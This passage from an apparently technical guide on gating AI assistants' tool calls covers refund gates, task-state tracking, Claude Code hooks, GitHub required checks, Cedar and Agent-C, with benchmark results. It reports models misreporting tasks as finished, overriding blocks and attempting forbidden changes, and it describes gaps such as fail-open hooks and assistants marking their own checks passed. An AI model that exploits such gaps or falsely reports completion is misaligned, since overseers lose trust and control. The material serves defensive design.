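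Stronger models may need gates less. But when Reddy and colleagues ran the same four gates with GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates refused at least one change in 43 of the 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 was still attempting forbidden changes. However, nobody has replicated this result, the confidence interval for the increase starts only 0.4 percentage points above zero, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

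Yu and colleagues tested a 26-billion-parameter open model on the airline tasks. Without gates, 66.3% of its data-changing calls broke the policy (36.8% under a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation). With the team's automatically generated gates, 2.6% did. In *SAGE* (2026), a study of language models that plan robot movements, a rule-based gate blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met, such as placing an object in a closed container. The gate raised the rate of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for the planner that made the most errors. For a planner whose design already prevented most errors, the increase was 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

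### What wrong refusals cost

The airline study also checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal counted as wrong if the reference solution makes the change that the gate blocked. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth, for basic economy fares, that the researchers had left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Refusals | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
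| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Precision is the share of a gate's refusals that were correct. The cancellation gate's refusals were all correct, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate blocked 20 legitimate changes for every forbidden one. If the shop had a refund gate with the same precision and each wrong refusal cost $12 in staff time, stopping one wrongful refund would cost $240, as much as the refund for order 7731, without counting the customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

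Precision also depends on how often the model breaks the rule. Let *v* be the share of requests that break it and *f* the share of legitimate requests that the gate refuses by mistake. If the gate catches every violation, its precision is *v* / (*v* + *f*(1 − *v*)). With *f* at 1%, the same gate has a precision of about 92% for a model that breaks the rule in 10% of its requests, but only about 9% for a better model that breaks it in 0.1%. Out of 10,000 requests from the better model, the gate would stop 10 violations and refuse about 100 legitimate requests. A gate that was useful with last year's model may therefore mostly refuse legitimate requests from this year's, so the shop should track *f* as well as precision.

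*Look Before You Leap* (2026) scores a gate on two separate scales. Safety is the share of admitted actions that do not go silently wrong, and applicability is the share of all actions that are both admitted and correct. A gate that refuses everything does no damage but has an applicability of zero. The paper recommends fixing a minimum level of safety and then choosing the setting with the highest applicability.

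Some wrong refusals do much less harm than others. A customer refused with `identity_not_verified` has to answer a question or two, and then the refund goes through. If a gate wrongly rejects her request as against policy, she can do nothing about it in the conversation, and a model that keeps retrying only wastes her time.

A gate can also refuse a legitimate request even when it applies its rule correctly. Yu and colleagues tested a simulated bank assistant whose gate allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or had paid before. Attackers who planted instructions in the material the assistant read succeeded in 46.5% of attempts without the gate and in none with it. But when a customer asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused the payment because the account number appeared only in that file. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%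 with the gate, though with only 16 tasks that drop could be due to chance.

Developers can find many bad rules before customers encounter them. When Yu and colleagues had a model write airline rules, ordinary software compared each rule with the tools' definitions and repaired or rejected 37% of them. Some rules used arguments that the tool doesn't have, and one required customer confirmation for eight tools that only look things up. Other faults appear only in use, so the researchers also replayed each gate over recorded conversations from an assistant without gates. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in conversations that had ended correctly.

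### Asking the model to check itself

A developer could ask the model to check each action before taking it. Nguyen's *VerAct* compared this with a system in which a language model proposes actions and symbolic rules check them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the symbolic version succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraints. Checking with language models reduced performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

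The constraints in the study included medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites. Code can compute all of these exactly, which gave it an advantage in the comparison, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes with dates and sums. The result supports using code for rules of this kind, but it doesn't show that code would do better on a rule that takes judgement, such as whether a customer's complaint is serious enough for an exception.

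Using a model to check actions also takes more time and computation. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an existing system, PolicyGuard, in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change to the data. It added 347 model calls over 250 airline conversations and made the simulations 74% longer on average. Their own gate called no model and took microseconds per decision.

### Gates in coding assistants

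In Claude Code, a developer can build a gate as a hook that runs before each tool call. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a script that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code sends the proposed command to the script, the script returns "deny" with a reason, and Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model. If a script returns nothing, the call still goes through the normal permission steps.

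By default, these hooks let the call proceed if they fail. A script returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and only code 2 blocks the call. Code 1, the usual Unix code for an error, normally lets the call proceed, and so does a timeout. If someone mistypes the script's location in the settings, the hook never runs and every command goes through. Since Claude Code version 2.1.295, developers can set a hook to block the call when the hook fails. Anthropic suggests testing this by deliberately leaving the script missing and checking that Claude Code refuses a harmless command.

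A gate can also miss commands it was meant to check. A Claude Code hook can have a filter so that it runs only for certain commands, but Anthropic calls the filter "best-effort" and recommends the product's permission system for a hard allow or deny. Claude Code also has more than one way to run a shell command. Since version 2.1.314, a hook on the main shell tool also covers commands that the model starts with another tool, Monitor. In older versions the hook may not cover both, so people using them may want to check.

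OpenAI's Codex also has hooks that run before a tool call. Unless an administrator manages them, its command hooks run only after someone has reviewed and trusted them. This gives some protection against malicious hooks in downloaded projects, but it also means that such a gate doesn't run until someone approves it.

### Required checks on code changes

GitHub, a service that stores code and its history, also enforces the gate on changes to that code. A project's owners can require named checks, such as a test run, to pass before anyone merges a change into the main version. The gate applies whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the change, and the checks must pass on the latest version of the change.

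According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, by default anyone with write permission can set the status of any check, so an assistant with that permission could mark its own tests as passed. Owners can prevent this by accepting results only from a specific app. The rules also don't apply to administrators by default, so an assistant using an administrator's account may be able to skip the checks.

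On GitHub, a skipped check blocks a merge in some cases but not in others. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that if a filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge. If a condition skips a single job, the job reports "Success" and the merge can go ahead. A job that depends on a failed job is also skipped and may not block the merge, so a change can get through despite a failed test. GitHub's remedy is to configure these dependent jobs to always run.

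### Policy engines

Cloud companies sell gates as a service. AWS's gateway sits between assistants and their tools and checks each call against rules written in Cedar, a language AWS designed for specifying who may do what. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". The gateway can also hide a tool from the model if the rules would deny every call to it.

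Cedar rules are simple enough for software to analyse mathematically. AWS's analysis can find a rule that permits everything, or one that never permits anything, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can't determine whether a consistent rule is the one the business wanted. In an example from AWS's documentation, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A trial run might catch that. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a log-only mode in which the engine records whether it would have allowed each call but doesn't enforce the decision.

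A Cedar rule can use the arguments of a call, which the model writes, and facts about the signed-in user, which come from a login token that the model can't alter. It can't look up earlier calls. A rule can therefore limit refunds to $500, but it can require an identity check before a refund only if other code adds the result of that check to the request. The gateway can run this code before it evaluates the rules, as HKU SPACE AI Hub describes, but developers have to write it and decide where it gets the result.

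## Keeping the list of finished steps outside the model

The gate on `issue_refund` works only if it has a record of which checks have already passed. The call's arguments don't include this, and the shop's database records who owns order 7731 but not what happened earlier in the conversation. The easiest design would be to have the model report which steps are done, since it has the whole conversation in its context.

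### Why the model's own account won't do

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how well models track their own progress in the telecom conversations of tau2-bench. The model had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or complete. The researchers worked out the right tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

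GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged their stage correctly at more than 90% of checkpoints before they had changed anything, and at 87% to 89% once the task was complete. In between, they were correct at 5.8% to 11.5%. Most of these wrong tags were for a stage the assistant had already left, and the rest marked completion too early.

Newer models have a different weakness. After the researchers stripped away some formatting around its tags, GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task, but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was complete. All its wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. If a model reports that a refund has not been issued when it already has been, a gate that relied on the report would allow a second refund.

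A model can also become more likely to report a step as finished when the step is no closer to being done. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models.

Asking a model to review its own work before it closes a task may not help. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) had a small model, Phi-4, plan the approval of a new supplier and then check its plan. The plan was correct, but one of its six steps lacked the evidence that the rules required. The model closed the task anyway in all three runs. Software that compared the evidence for each step with a written definition of "done" kept that step open in all three. Salas tested only one scenario, which he wrote himself, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show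 how common it is.

Assistants are less likely to finish longer tasks. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked Claude Code and Codex to collect a set number of items from code repositories. The assistants completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. Cai and colleagues conclude that an assistant should stop only when an external verifier confirms the count.

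### The task-state machine

Zhang and colleagues keep the list in a small data structure that they call a task-state machine. It has four parts, written *G* = (*V*, *E*, σ, α):

- *V* is the set of steps.
- *E* is the set of prerequisites. A pair (*u*, *v*) means that step *v* requires step *u*.
- σ gives each step one of four statuses: open, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the assistant to repeat.

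Nobody sets a status directly. Software works it out each time by applying these rules in order:

1. If an instruction has cancelled the step, it is cancelled.
2. Otherwise, if a valid receipt shows that the step ran, it is done.
3. Otherwise, if any prerequisite is not done, it is blocked.
4. Otherwise it is open.

When asked for a step, the assistant should carry it out exactly once if it is open, say what is missing if it is blocked, and decline if it is cancelled. If the step is already done, the assistant should confirm the earlier result unless α permits a repeat. The model's prose never counts as a receipt. A later section explains how to make receipts hard to forge.

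The shop needs a stricter rule, under which a required check counts as done only if its receipt records a pass. If `check_eligibility` runs and returns a failure, the step stays open and the refund stays blocked.

Suppose the customer has proved who she is, the model has looked up order 7731 (two lamps at $120 each), and the eligibility check has passed for $240. Before the model requests the refund, she writes, "Actually, I'll keep one of the lamps. Please refund only $120."

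| Step | Requires | Status before her message | Status after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the identity of the order's owner | Nothing | Done | Done |
| Look up order 7731 | Identity | Done | Done |
| Check eligibility for $240 | Order lookup | Done | Done |
| Refund $240 | Identity, eligibility for $240 | Open | Cancelled |
| Check eligibility for $120 | Order lookup | Not on the list | Open |
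| Refund $120 | Identity, eligibility for $120 | Not on the list | Blocked |

The old eligibility check stays marked as done because it happened, but no current step depends on it. If the model now requests a $120 refund, the gate blocks the request and reports which check is missing.

A model probably has to interpret her message, since customers don't write in a fixed format. That is safe as long as the interpretation can only add or cancel requests. In the projects that Zhang and colleagues studied, the user owned the plan and could also drop a prerequisite. The customer must not have that power, or she could bypass the identity check by writing "skip the identity check, I'm in a hurry." The shop's developers write the prerequisites, and only receipts can mark a step as done.

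### Showing, telling and enforcing

Developers can show the list of finished steps to the model, tell the model what follows from it, or refuse actions that conflict with it. Zhang and colleagues compared these options on the same tasks with the same model.

In each test episode, the model acted as a project agent for a company buying equipment. It received a plan of 5 to 18 steps, such as selecting a supplier or negotiating the price, followed by a fixed schedule of 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan halfway through. As traps, the user twice asked for a blocked step, twice mentioned a finished step again as though it were a new request, and once asked about a cancelled step. The user also made one genuine request to redo finished work.

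To carry out a step, the model had to write a line containing the step's code and the work order number from the user's latest message. Ordinary code, rather than another model, compared these lines with the right answer. An episode counted as a success only if the model made no mistakes, because one duplicate order is enough to harm the customer.

There were four conditions:

- Transcript: the model had only the plan and the conversation so far.
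- Checklist: every user message ended with an accurate list of all the steps and their statuses.
- Directive: software matched each message to a step and added one line, such as "step s10 is already DONE", with an instruction about what to do.
- Gate: the model received the same directives, and software also refused any booking that conflicted with the recorded status.

The table shows the share of successful episodes for ten-step plans, with 128 episodes in each cell. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before each reply.

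| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, each stronger use of the list helped. With reasoning, models did much better from the transcript alone, and the differences between neighbouring conditions were small enough to be due to chance. On denser 15-step plans, the 235B model with reasoning succeeded in 63% of episodes with the transcript alone, 88% with the checklist, 95% with directives and 93% with the gate.

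The 98% is weak evidence about the model, because Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate with a trivial program that tried to carry out every request, and it succeeded in 99% of episodes. Success in this condition depends almost entirely on whether the list is right.

The scoring also makes the gate look somewhat better than it is. Models sometimes wrote the booking line inside a refusal, and the main scoring counted that as carrying out the step. When the researchers excused those cases, the 235B model without reasoning scored 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the gap between directives and the gate was no longer statistically significant.

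A stronger model may not need the list to finish such a project. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning, completed all 32 episodes from the transcript alone when the plan included an instruction to do each step only once, but only 16 when the plan left that instruction out. I expect today's best models to do at least as well, though 32 successful episodes are not a guarantee.

### A finished step, done again

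In one episode, a model had an accurate list of finished steps and still gave the wrong answer. At turn 15, the user asked for the delivery insurance certificate, and the model obtained it under work order W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order number, W7375, but didn't ask it to redo anything. The model should have confirmed the earlier certificate.

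With only the transcript, the model booked the work again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it again. With the directive, it replied that it had already completed the work under W1941. In the gate condition, it also cited the old booking, so there was no duplicate booking for the gate to refuse.

The researchers replayed 248 such moments from the transcript condition to see why this happens. The 235B model repeated the step in 52 of them, and 42 of those replies never mentioned that the step was done. In those cases it treated the message as a new order, confirmed that the prerequisites were met and went ahead. When the researchers sampled several replies to each message, the model repeated the step 21% of the time. Adding the checklist to the message cut that rate to 10%, and adding the directive cut it to 1%. Deleting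 the model's own earlier booking from the conversation raised the rate to 79%, so the model was relying mainly on its past replies to track what it had done.

The shop could easily have the same problem. A customer who writes "Any news on my refund? Please sort it out" is asking about the $240 she is already owed, but a model could read the message as a request for another $240. If the list shows the refund as done, the gate blocks a second one unless someone with authority has allowed a repeat.

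Zhang and colleagues also let the model keep its own unverified list. The model did better with this list than with the accurate checklist (70% against 55%), although the advantage almost disappeared under more lenient scoring. The list didn't stop the model from repeating steps. In 24 of the 26 cases where it redid a step on the turn that mentioned that step, its list already showed the step as done.

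### When the list is wrong

A gate that relies on a wrong list of finished steps enforces the list's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping "done" marks and deleting prerequisites. The success rate with the gate fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with about 6.5.

A false "done" was the worst error. It ruined all 12 episodes in which it was the only error, because the model was told the work was finished and so never did it. At the shop, a false "done" on the identity check would let a stranger's refund through. The remedy is to rebuild the list from the receipts instead of editing it in place. Rebuilding it would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors changed across three error rates. Yang and colleagues similarly advise that when coding assistants resume long jobs, their progress notes should store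 each established outcome with its evidence and list pending checks separately.

A model can also make errors when it builds the list. In this study, the model under test turned the written plan into steps and prerequisites. It extracted the original prerequisites almost perfectly but was less reliable at recording changes to the plan. When the user dropped a prerequisite, for example, the 35B model recorded the change correctly in only 68% of episodes. These mistakes made the 235B model's gate fail in at most two of 128 episodes, and simple software could detect the harmful ones, such as a cancelled step that was still listed as a prerequisite. The shop can avoid most of these errors by having its developers write the four steps by hand.

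Matching messages to steps caused more trouble. The matcher was another call to the same model, and it was almost always right while the user kept to the study's standard phrases. When a different model reworded the requests, for example changing "place the main equipment order" to "the major equipment acquisition", the matcher's accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%. But success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives. A single misread message could produce an instruction such as "already done" for a step that had not been done, and the model followed it. The transcript and checklist conditions, which had no matcher, did not get significantly worse.

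Tool calls reduce the need for a matcher, because the call itself names the step. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test so that each step was a real tool, and the 235B model succeeded in 34%, 62%, 96% and 98% of episodes in the four conditions. The 35B model did no better with the gate than with directives, at 88% for both. When the user asked for a blocked step, the model sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites and then the step. The gate allowed each call when the model made it, but the user had not asked for the prerequisites. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user had not requested raised success to 96%.

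The model's reply can also mislead the user after a refusal. In the original test, the model received notice of a refused booking only on the next turn, after the user had seen the reply. For the 35B model, 70 of 86 such replies read as though the work was done. When the gate returned the refusal before the model wrote its final reply, none of 89 did. The shop should also return refusals before the final reply, so that a customer never reads "I've refunded you" about a refund the gate has blocked.

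### Where enforcement helped, and where it made no difference

The researchers then used the airline tasks in tau2-bench, which Reddy and colleagues also used to test their handwritten gates. Here a model turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules, and software checked each proposed change against those rules and the current database. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 39% of 100 runs without the gate and 54% with it. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from 4 to 26 percentage points.

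Weaker measures helped almost as much. Success was 52% when the software only showed the model how the rules applied to each record, and 49% when it blocked a forbidden change once, with an explanation, but allowed it if the model repeated the request. These rates and the gate's are too close to rank, but the number of forbidden changes that went through differed: 26 with no measure, 8 with the one-time block, 4 with the information shown, and none with the gate. In one case where the model overrode the block, the simulated customer insisted that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the model wrote that it would "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

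The same gate did not measurably change Qwen3.6-35B's success rate, which went from 73% to 75.5% over 200 runs in each condition. Only 7 of the 200 ungated runs of this smaller but newer model broke a rule in a way the gate could catch, so the gate had little to fix. The model's mistakes were mostly wrong flight, payment or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed. Still, no forbidden changes went through with the gate, which matters to a shop that wants a guarantee even when the average success rate doesn't change.

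In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) tested another way of keeping state outside the model. Their software stores the records that lookup tools return, shows them to the model before every reply, and checks proposed changes against them. In the retail tasks, for example, it checks that the order belongs to the authenticated user, that an order was delivered before it is returned, and that a refund goes to a payment method in the records. Because a change might fail, the software updates its records only from lookups. After a refund, the model has to look up the order again before the stored record changes.

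With the model Kimi K2.5, this raised success from 57.5% to 70.6% in retail and from 69% to 74% in airline. In telecom, success fell for all three models in Uddin and colleagues' main comparison, in Kimi's case from 90.8% to 76.5%. Telecom customers can also change the system's state, so the stored records may have been out of date, though other causes may have contributed. The shop has a milder version of this problem if its staff can change an order while the assistant is talking to the customer.

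### Where enforcement did harm

Enforcement did worst on *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), which tests whether an assistant remembers to do things later. The test simulates a week with 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step, the assistant reads a short scene, picks an everyday activity, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task might be to take asthma medication at 21:00 or to book an appointment when a slot opens on a website. The assistant can't see the clock or the website until it checks them.

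The score, Set-F1, is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts tasks the assistant did when they were due, *FP* counts actions it took that were not due, and *FN* counts due tasks it missed. A perfect assistant scores 1.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison here with two kinds of gate. One refused any action that the matcher had not judged to be due. The other used only recorded status and refused any task already done or cancelled. The table gives the average of four runs.

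| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate using the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate using recorded status only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For the 35B model, the gate that used the matcher's judgement did worse than having no list at all. The matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks, and the gate blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct. For the 235B model, the matcher marked most of the wrong actions as due, so the gate let them through. The checklist did best or tied for best with both models, because it reminded the model what each task was waiting for and left the judgement to it. All of these runs repeat the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other scenarios.

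Later work has kept that division. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, store pending tasks outside the model but let a model judge when each is due. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their method scored 0.76 on PM-Bench, compared with 0.52 without any memory.

A rule can also fail when code applies it perfectly. Salas wrote a rule for deciding whether a set of policy documents was complete enough to support a decision. The rule worked on Salas's own 12 scenarios. On 30 document sets prepared separately, it caught all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all 7 complete ones, because its definition of "complete" didn't match the reviewers'.

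### When enforcement is worth it

The airline results show why enforcement helps mainly when the model often attempts forbidden actions. Without the gate, the 235B model committed a violation that the gate could have caught in 24% of runs, and success rose by 15 points with the gate. The 35B model did so in only 3.5% of runs, so even perfect recovery from every refusal would have raised success by about 3.5 points. On PM-Bench, the state didn't contain enough information to determine whether an action was allowed, so the gate enforced a model's guesses.

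Before the shop builds a gate, it can check whether its records can settle each rule. Those records show whether the owner of order 7731 has passed an identity check, whether the eligibility pass covers $120, and whether the refund has already gone out. They can't settle whether a customer who writes "please sort it out" is complaining about a late refund or asking for a new one. The model can ask her which she means, and the gate can refuse a second refund whatever she answers.

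## Enforcing the order of steps, and what cannot be forced

A programmer wrote the refund gate's two ordering rules into its code. That is manageable for a shop with four tools, but not for one with thirty tools and a long policy. The alternative is to write each rule in a small special-purpose language, for example "before `get_order`, a successful identity check for the owner of that order", and have one program test every tool call against all the rules.

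Regulators asked for software that enforces the order of steps long before AI assistants existed. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that the agency requires companies to keep, and paragraph 11.10(f) calls for "operational system checks to enforce permitted sequencing of steps and events, as appropriate". The wording dates from 1997 and was still in place in August 2026, according to *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of federal regulations. Such a check might stop a worker from signing for an ingredient before adding it to a batch of medicine. The rule doesn't apply to a shop's refunds.

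### How Agent-C checks a rule

Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C around a language for ordering rules. It has five basic forms, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

- `Before`: whenever tool A runs, tool B must already have run.
- `After`: whenever A runs, B must run at some later point.
- `Seq`: A must run, and B must run after it.
- `Forall`: every call to A must meet a condition, such as never deleting the folder `/root`.
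- `Exists`: at least one call to A must meet a condition.

In this language, the shop's rule for looking up an order would read roughly as follows:

```
before(
    get_order(order_id = o), True,
    f: verify_identity(details = .*),
    output(f) != "failure" && state(order_owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the tool that the rule restricts, and `True` means that the rule applies to every order. The next line names the call that must have come earlier. The last line requires that the identity check did not fail and that the account it returned owns this order. `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call. `state(...)` reads a value from the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies.

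Agent-C keeps a trace in which each entry holds a tool's name, its arguments, the database values read just before the call, and the output. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the database values that the rules for this tool need.
2. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver, which is a program that works out whether any values could make a formula true.
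5. If Z3 finds that the formula can be true, the harness runs the call. Otherwise Agent-C discards it.

For the rule above, the formula is

∀*t* ( *T*ₜ = get_order ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t* ( *T*ₜ′ = verify_identity ∧ *y*ₜ′ ≠ failure ∧ *y*ₜ′ = owner(*x*ₜ) ) )

Here *T*ₜ is the tool that ran at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the order requested, and *y*ₜ′ is the output at the earlier step *t′*. In words, every order lookup comes after an identity check that returned that order's owner.

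The solver tests whether the conversation could still continue in at least one way that satisfies every rule. Requiring every possible continuation to satisfy them would be useless, because a later call could always break one. Looking up an order without first checking identity fails immediately, because no later step can put a check before the lookup. But if an `After` rule requires the assistant to close every file it opens, opening a file passes the test because the assistant can still close it later.

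Agent-C's published algorithm accepts a call only when the solver, Z3, finds that the formula can be true, so Agent-C should refuse the call (fail closed) if Z3 runs past its two-minute limit. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the conversation, although the shop's staff may do so.

### Generating another call

How Agent-C handles a refused call depends on whether it can control the model's text generation. With an open-weight model, which runs on the developer's own computers, Agent-C can see the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and can rewind the text. The model writes the tool's name and arguments one at a time, and if an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C rewinds only that argument. The solver then tests the complete call. If the call fails, Agent-C rewinds to the tool's name and the model writes another call.

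Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outsiders the control over their closed models that rewinding requires. For these models, Agent-C waits for a complete call, tests it and, if it fails, sends the entire prompt again. The guarantee is the same but takes more computation. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It succeeded in 42.1% of tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Each time the harness called on the model, the discarded text averaged 18 tokens with rewinding and 257 with repeated prompting.

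Both versions have a retry limit. If the model reaches it without producing an acceptable call, Agent-C substitutes a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which changes no data and only adds a message to the conversation listing possible reasons for the failure. The task continues, and the model can use the message to ask the customer a question, try something else or hand the request to a person.

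### The refund, call by call

Suppose order 7731 belongs to account 118, and the shop has also written `before` rules. These require an identity pass for the order's owner and an eligibility pass for the same order and amount before any refund. The model starts with the order lookup, as it did in the bad run.

| Proposed call | Can the rules still hold? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` for 7731 | No, the trace has no identity check | Agent-C discards the call |
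| `verify_identity` with the customer's email address | Yes, no rule restricts this tool | It runs and returns account 118 |
| `get_order` for 7731 | Yes, account 118 owns the order | It runs |
| `issue_refund` for $240 | No, the trace has no eligibility pass | Agent-C discards the call |
| `check_eligibility` for $240 | Yes | It runs and returns a pass |
| `issue_refund` for $240 | Yes | The shop refunds $240 |

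The model has to ask the customer for her email address between the first two calls, because Agent-C doesn't write that question for it. In one recorded test conversation, Qwen3-8B tried to open a customer's order and Agent-C blocked the attempt. The model then looked the customer up by name and zip code and completed the exchange he wanted.

In another test, a simulated customer named Sophia Hernandez proved her own identity and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. She insisted that the other account was also hers. A model running under AgentSpec, an earlier rule system, tried to open the order. Agent-C blocked the same lookup because the database listed a different owner, and the model eventually transferred her to a human agent.

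### What the 100% measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. They added 34 tasks in which the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids, bringing the total to 199.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With Agent-C | GPT-5 | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that obeyed the rules | 77.4% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Task success, headline figure | 71.8% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
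| Task success, ordinary retail tasks | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Task success, ordinary airline tasks | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The headline success figures for Agent-C are somewhat higher than the detailed results imply. Weighting the retail and airline rows by their 115 and 50 tasks gives success rates with Agent-C of 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64.3% for GPT-5. Those are gains of 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 and 4.5 in the headline figures. Some of the gain comes from the definition of success, which counts a run as a failure if the assistant gets the right result but breaks a rule, such as by skipping a check.

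The 100% is the share of runs whose trace obeyed the rules the researchers wrote. The solver enforces those same rules, so a lower figure would have meant a bug. The more informative results are how often the models broke the rules when nothing stopped them, and that stopping them didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks. In the 17 retail tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, it obeyed them in only 4, and in 5 it did the harmful thing the customer wanted. Newer models probably resist such customers better.

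The 100% also depends on what the trace can show. The retail policy requires the customer's approval before the assistant changes an order, so the researchers gave the model a tool named `action_confirmed` that records this approval in the trace. Their rules require a call to this tool before any change. As described, the tool only makes a record, so a model that called it without asking the customer would still satisfy the rule and count towards the 100%.

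With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 44% longer under Agent-C than with no safeguards, an average of 480 seconds instead of 333. DynaGuard, which uses a second model as its judge, took 494 seconds and prevented fewer violations.

### Who writes the rules, and how they go wrong

Agent-C enforces its rules even when they are wrong. Kamath and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and note that many companies lack the expertise to do so. In *AgentLTL* (2026), another system for checking the order of tool calls, developers also write the rules themselves. They write them directly in terms of the tools' names and argument types to avoid translating from ordinary language.

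Experts also make mistakes when writing these rules. The retail policy allows refunds to "the original payment method, or an existing gift card". The researchers' rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so unless the refund tool does its own check, a refund could go to a gift card that isn't on the customer's account.

Like a single gate, a rule has to cover every route to the action it restricts. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, when some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the shop later adds a tool that cancels orders and refunds the customer, its rules about `issue_refund` won't cover that tool until somebody extends them.

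Developers increasingly have a language model translate the policy into rules, a process researchers call autoformalization. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the list of tools and one worked example, and it wrote a full set of rules. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones. Every run obeyed the rules, and 42.1% of tasks succeeded.

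That result is weaker than it looks, because ordinary customers don't try to read other people's data. The paper prints one of the model's rules next to the handwritten version. The handwritten rule lets the assistant open a customer's profile only if an earlier identity check returned that same customer. The model's rule, as printed, requires a successful identity check but then accepts any customer's profile. It also contains six extra conditions joined by "or". Each holds automatically in any conversation that never uses the tool it restricts, so together they block almost nothing. The researchers call both versions correct and point out that other rules repeat the extra checks. But this rule would have let the assistant open a neighbour's profile for a customer who had proved only her own identity.

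Other evidence suggests that mistakes of meaning are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that language models write formal rules with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but no study it covers reports an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a translation can omit a clause, add a rule that the policy doesn't contain, or misstate a condition. The paper recommends checking that at least one formal rule covers each requirement in the policy. This check would catch a missing rule, but not the missing word "existing".

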